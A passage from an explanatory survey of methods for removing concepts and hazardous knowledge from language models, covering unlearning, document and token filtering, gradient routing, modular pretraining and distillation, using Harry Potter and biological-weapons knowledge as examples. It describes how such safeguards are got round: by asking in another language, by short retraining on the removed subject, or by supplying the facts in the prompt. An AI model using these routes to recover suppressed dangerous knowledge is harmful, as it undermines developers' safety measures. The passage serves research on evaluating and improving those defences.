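EMBER edits the embeddings of selected tokens, so its effect depends on how a concept is worded. Suslik and colleagues used only English text and acknowledge that their edits would not suppress a concept when someone asks about it using tokens from another language. For example, 哈利·波特, the Chinese name for Harry Potter, keeps its original embeddings. The phrase "the boy who lived" probably does too, because EMBER skips any token that also occurs in the neutral sentences, and these four words are common. The accompanying edit to the MLP layers might affect both phrasings if they share features with "Harry Potter" in the model, but Suslik and colleagues did not test this.

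### Where a concept ends

Before removing the concept of Harry Potter from a model, a developer has to decide what the concept includes. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka et al., 2025) defines a concept as an entity together with its direct relations. The paper represents each fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort). The concept is the set $U$ of all triplets in the model's knowledge that have Harry Potter as subject or object.

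A model $M$ has unlearned the concept if its answers never supply one of these facts. For every prompt $x$ and every triplet $u$ in $U$,

$$u\notin g(x)\;\Rightarrow\;u\notin g\big(x\,M(x)\big),$$

where $g$ extracts the triplets from a text and $x\,M(x)$ is the prompt followed by the answer. If someone asks who defeated Voldemort and the model answers "Harry Potter", it fails. Nobody can check every prompt, so Yamashita and colleagues test two cases. In node unlearning, the prompt gives facts about the character and the model should not name him. In edge unlearning, the prompt names him and the model should not supply the facts. The reversal curse is a good reason to test both, since a model can know a fact in only one direction.

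One paper's method finds the facts to remove by prompting the model to list triplets about the target. It discards those that the original model doesn't classify as true, then trains the model to make the rest less probable. The prompting is repeated each round, so facts that survived one round can come up in the next. The method doesn't need the original training text, and the paper reports success on facts about real people and invented authors.

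The definition is clear enough to test, but some of what it includes and excludes is odd. It includes the fact that J. K. Rowling created Harry Potter, which a developer might well want to keep as a fact about Rowling. It excludes the fact that Dumbledore is headmaster of Hogwarts because that fact doesn't mention Harry, though a model that keeps enough such facts could reconstruct much of the story. Even a model that had never encountered the novels would violate the formal requirement about half the time if asked to choose between Harry and Ron. Yamashita and colleagues leave procedural knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, for later work.

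With dangerous knowledge, the boundary may depend on how someone uses a concept rather than on which facts belong to it. An explanation of how phishing emails deceive people can help a criminal write one or an employee spot one. Kale and Harris's ConceptGuard benchmark covers 68 such dual-use concepts, including cybersecurity, encryption and disinformation. Each of its 2,583 pairs combines a harmful request and answer with a benign request and answer about the same concept.

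They fine-tuned four models on both halves of the pairs, then tried to make them unlearn only the harmful half. An automatic judge rated answers to harmful requests for harmfulness and answers to benign requests for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. Separation is the helpfulness score minus the harmfulness score. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
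|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO (a variant of NPO) | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL (lowers the scores of harmful tokens) | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned on the benign half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent removed the harmful answers, but also most of the helpful ones. RMU did best, but reached only half the separation of a model that had never trained on the harmful half. That model shows that high separation is possible, but it may still have the dangerous knowledge, since it could have learned much of it in its original training.

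RMU worked better on larger Qwen models, with separation rising from 0.26 at 3 billion parameters to 0.53 at 32 billion. Part of this improvement came from the models themselves, since separation before any fine-tuning also rose, from 0.22 to 0.38. Kale and Harris used the same untuned settings throughout, so careful tuning might improve the results. But separation was poor even though a method could have used style to tell the harmful answers, written by GPT-3.5, from the benign ones, written by GPT-5.

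The model affected which concepts were hard to separate more than the method did. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on the smallest Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four on Llama. The difficulty therefore probably comes from how each model learns to represent what the harmful and benign uses share, rather than from the concept itself.

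### Why related knowledge suffers

If every phrasing of a harmful request relies on the same internal state, one edit to that state could affect them all, but it would also affect benign requests that use it.

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, measured some of this sharing for knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. They paired hazardous questions with harmless ones on the same topic and found the main directions in which the model's states differed between the two. They found the main directions for ordinary useful text separately. If $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two sets of directions and $r$ is the number of hazardous directions, the overlap is

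$$\Omega=\frac1r\sum_{i=1}^{r}\cos^2\theta_i,$$

which is 0 if the sets are at right angles and 1 if the useful directions include all the hazardous ones. Across three models and three subjects, it was between about 0.19 and 0.32.

For example, suppose a hazardous direction and a useful direction have an overlap of 0.25, which puts them 60 degrees apart. Removing the hazardous direction completely also removes a quarter of the useful signal, measured by its squared length. Removing only the part at right angles to the useful direction preserves the useful signal but leaves a quarter of the hazardous signal. No edit along these two directions can remove all of the hazardous signal and keep all of the useful signal.

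Das and Roy's method, LOCUS, protects the useful directions, then trains a small set of weights to remove more of the hazardous knowledge. On Qwen3-8B, it reduced accuracy on four-option questions about hazardous subjects from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of the model's performance on general tests. Gradient ascent on the whole model reduced accuracy to 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of general performance. Shao and colleagues found that general tests can miss damage to closely related facts, so the actual damage may be greater. Short retraining on the hazardous subjects also brought back much of the knowledge, though more slowly than with the other methods.

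Suslik and colleagues' results show that removing a concept also harms a model's answers about similar topics. Before removal, Llama correctly answered 79.3% of open-ended questions about similar topics, such as other fantasy novels when the concept was Harry Potter. After RMU this fell to 44.9%, while its score on the broader MMLU test fell only from 65.0% to 62.2%. With EMBER added, it answered 56.4% of the similar-topic questions correctly. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same topics fell much less, from 92.4% to 78.0%, so some of the lost answers may be refusals or confusion rather than lost facts. Either way, removing Harry Potter would often worsen the model's answers about other fantasy novels.

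## Keeping a concept out during training

A developer could remove a concept from the training text, so that the model never learns it, instead of removing it from a trained model. Such a model has no learned facts about the concept to suppress, and anything it can still do with the concept must come from its other knowledge or from the prompt.

### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train models that know little about biological weapons. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then flagged every training document with at least two of these terms. Their stricter filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training text. A milder version sent flagged documents from the last stage of training to a classifier, which restored the harmless ones. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter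 models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering.

A similar filter for Harry Potter might remove any document that contains two of the words "Hogwarts", "Voldemort" and "Quidditch". It would rightly keep articles about Prince Harry, but it would also keep a Chinese plot summary unless the developer had added Chinese terms to the list.

A model can score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge just by always picking the longest of the four answers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test, and their unrelated abilities showed no apparent decline.

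The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of retraining on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best post-training methods. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly reversed the effect of one of those methods, but the filtered models learned nothing about the subject from it.

O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models 1,000 new questions, each with a biology abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well. They lacked the facts but could still understand and use a passage that stated them, presumably because they had learned enough about genes and viruses from the remaining text. A model trained on no text about Harry Potter could probably also answer questions about him if the prompt included a chapter of the novels.

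### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents discards unrelated text when only one sentence is about the subject, and it misses short mentions in documents about something else. A model can learn from such mentions. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2 picked up some basic French even though its training documents were in English, with only occasional French phrases.

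Rathi and Radford tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving knowledge of biology. They first labelled a sample of text using a sparse autoencoder. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it activated at least one and was next to a token already labelled medical. They then trained a small classifier on this sample to label the rest of the training text. The classifier used the words on both sides of each token, so it could distinguish a virus in a patient from one in a computer.

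The tokens labelled as medical were filtered in two ways. Loss masking keeps them in the model's context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

An ordinary model could predict medical text as well as the largest models trained with document filtering while using about 30 times less computing. For the largest models trained with token removal, the difference was over 7,000 times. Token filtering also did less damage to knowledge of biology than document filtering for the same loss of medical knowledge. Both methods worked better on larger models, but even a small rise in labelling errors made filtering much less effective.

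When the largest models were retrained on medical papers, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much text as the RMU-unlearned model to catch up with an ordinary model. The ratio was 3 for loss masking and 13 for removal. The gap between loss masking and removal suggests that a model learns something useful about words by reading them in context, even if it never has to predict them.

The filtered models still used some medical words, but mostly wrongly, which is close to having the strings without the concept. For example, one wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

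A probe could easily have suggested that the filtered models still had a concept of medicine. Linear probes separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in ordinary ones, but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models were mainly separating text like their training data from text unlike it. By the same reasoning, a probe might detect Harry Potter passages in a model that had never trained on any, because they are unfamiliar. A better test would be whether the probe can tell passages about Quidditch from passages about potions.

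### Inferring what the text leaves out

A filter can remove only text that a person or classifier recognises as being about the subject. A model might still infer the missing information from the remaining text.

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested this by hiding five cities, including Paris and Tokyo, behind codes such as "City 50337". GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on about 5,000 statements for each city, which gave only its distance and direction from known cities. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so that no single statement would reveal the hidden city, and the distances included some random error.

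They then asked the model about the codes without showing it any of the statements. It named the correct city 56% of the time. Asked which food is commonly eaten there, it gave the right answer an average probability of 57%, even though the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. The model did far worse when it was shown up to 200 of the statements in the prompt instead of being trained on them, so it had probably identified the cities during training.

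In another task, the model saw only inputs and outputs of unnamed functions, but could often write down a simple function such as $x+14$ and calculate its inverse. It struggled with more complex functions. When each example came from one of two functions and neither was named, the model did better than chance at identifying the pair but was usually wrong. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. Both models are old, so these failures are weak evidence of what current models would miss.

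Later experiments found that models make similar inferences about their own behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two experiments by Betley and colleagues. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code could say that its code was insecure, and a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds also acted in other ways as if it came from that century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can also use facts stated earlier in training to interpret later examples of behaviour.

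*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for many such results. Fine-tuning often adds nearly the same vector to the model's states whatever the input, which pushes the model towards a general concept it already has. This could explain the bird names, but it can't fully explain the cities, because a single fixed vector couldn't link five codes to five different places.

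GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris, including its location and food, and only had to link the code to the city. The experiment is therefore good evidence that hiding a name doesn't hide a familiar concept. A developer who replaced "Harry Potter" with "Person 50337" in new training text would achieve little if the model had already been trained on the novels. The experiment is much weaker evidence that a model could learn about the character and his story from hints alone. The filtered text would have to contain enough information about him, which it might if the developer removed the novels but left reviews and interviews with the actors.

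### Steering a concept into weights that can be deleted

Gradient routing keeps all the text but controls which weights learn from it. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, instead reserve part of the network for a subject and block the updates that examples about it would make elsewhere. In its simplest form, the update to weight $\theta_j$ from an example $x$ is

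$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j-\eta\,m_j(x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\theta_j},$$

where $L$ is the prediction error, $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $m_j(x)$ is a mask. For an ordinary example the mask is 1 everywhere. For an example labelled as being about Harry Potter, it is 1 for the reserved weights and 0 for all others. After training, the developer deletes the reserved weights.

Cloud and colleagues argue that this method doesn't depend on complete labels. If it did, the developer might as well filter the text. They credit an effect they call absorption, in which the reserved weights learn to recognise the subject from labelled examples. Those weights then help to predict unlabelled text about it, which leaves less error for the other weights to learn from.

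In their clearest demonstration, the researchers routed a single token, "California". Whenever a model with 303 million parameters had to predict it, they let the training update pass through only one of the many numbers in the model's hidden states. After training, the tokens most closely tied to that number included "Oregon", "Texas", "Florida" and "Sacramento", none of which had been routed. The model had therefore grouped the tokens by meaning. But this means that trying to remove only California would also remove some of Oregon, and routing "Hogwarts" might also draw in words from other fantasy novels.

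They also routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", in a larger model. Deleting the reserved part of the model at first raised its loss (average prediction error) even more on ordinary text than on virology text. After brief retraining on both, the loss was 0.182 above its original level on virology text and 0.032 above it on ordinary text. The increase on virology text was still 0.171 when the 20 routed tokens were left out of the calculation, so the effect went well beyond those tokens.

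*Memorization Sinks* (2025) found problems with a similar method for isolating passages a model had memorised through repetition. The model performed worse than an ordinary one even before the reserved neurons were deleted, and deleting them did more harm the longer the model had been trained.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reduced this kind of damage in two ways. The earlier method, from Cloud and colleagues, blocked gradients as they passed through the network, which also distorted the updates to the reserved weights. The newer method calculates all the gradients normally, then discards the unwanted updates. It also switches off the reserved weights while the model trains on text known to be unrelated to the concept, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.

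One experiment tested the method with incomplete labels by trying to remove Spanish from small models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one test, 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had taken effect. If the labelled Spanish had been filtered out instead, all of the unlabelled text would have taken effect. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. However, Spanish and English have very different vocabularies, which probably makes them easier to separate than Harry Potter and other fantasy.

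A harder test was to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. An ordinary model needed about 5% less compute to learn the other subjects equally well. Restoring the biology took 350 steps of retraining, compared with 50 steps after RMU and 350 after a strict filter that had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

The newest version, by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, adds a small removable module for each subject to every MLP layer. The layer's output is

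$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the main MLP, which is always on, and each other $m_i$ is 1 or 0 depending on whether the developer includes that module. One training run can therefore produce versions with different subjects removed, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each version.

Roland and colleagues tested four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, in a model with 800 million parameters. When every document was labelled, the method roughly matched filtering. They then labelled only half of the training text and let unlabelled text update every module. After deletion, the model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training. The filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through, because the unlabelled documents had stayed in its training text.

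The method's results remained close to those of filtering in models with up to 5 billion parameters, though the researchers trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. They also warn that it may be impossible for any method to separate subjects that overlap heavily. Their retraining test used about half a million tokens per subject, a far weaker attack than the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues used.

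### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

All these methods have to be in place before training begins. For a model that already exists, Lee and colleagues propose unlearning followed by distillation. They first suppress the subject with an ordinary unlearning method, then train a new, randomly initialised model to copy the unlearned model's next-token probabilities. The new model learns to behave like the unlearned one but doesn't inherit its weights, where suppressed knowledge could remain. They showed that a bilingual model keeps traces of Korean even when it imitates an English-only one.

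Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before repairing it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its strength. When $\alpha$ is 0 the weights stay as they are, and when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1 the model restarts from random weights. More damage made the subject harder to relearn, but the repair took more computing. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered text and used 60–80% of the computing that model needed. The method needed labels for only 0.01% of the training text.

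Those figures come from small models that were trained to forget either Korean or multiplication and division. On Gemma-2-2B, a weaker version of the method also slowed the relearning of dangerous biology and cybersecurity, but lowered general knowledge scores by about 5 points. Lee and colleagues blame the drop on the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

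Distillation also depends on how well the unlearning worked. If the unlearned model still explains in Russian who Harry Potter is, as Eldan and Russinovich's model did, the new model can learn that from it. Distillation can remove hidden traces of a concept, but it won't remove knowledge that the unlearned model still gives when a question is worded differently.

### Wordings or the means of forming the concept

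Filtering removes a very large number of a concept's wordings from the training data. If it removes enough of them, the model never forms a detailed concept, as the confused answers about bone cysts suggest. But the model can still learn about the concept from any wording the filter misses, or from the prompt. Token filtering catches more of the wordings, but the model can still learn in both of these ways.

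Distillation passes on whatever the unlearned model still expresses, so it removes the concept only in the wordings that the unlearning covered. Gradient routing comes closest to acting on the concept itself, because unlabelled text about the concept mostly trains the weights that the developer will delete. The experiments tested this with unlabelled text in the same language as the labelled text, or with related words. Nobody in these studies labelled a subject only in English and then checked whether Chinese text about it had trained the same weights.

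Even after gradient routing, a model can form the concept again. Shilov and colleagues expect their models, like filtered ones, to use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. A model can form the concept of Harry Potter from ordinary ideas such as orphans, boarding schools and magic, along with the ability to follow a story. A developer can't remove these ideas or that ability without making the model useless for other fiction.
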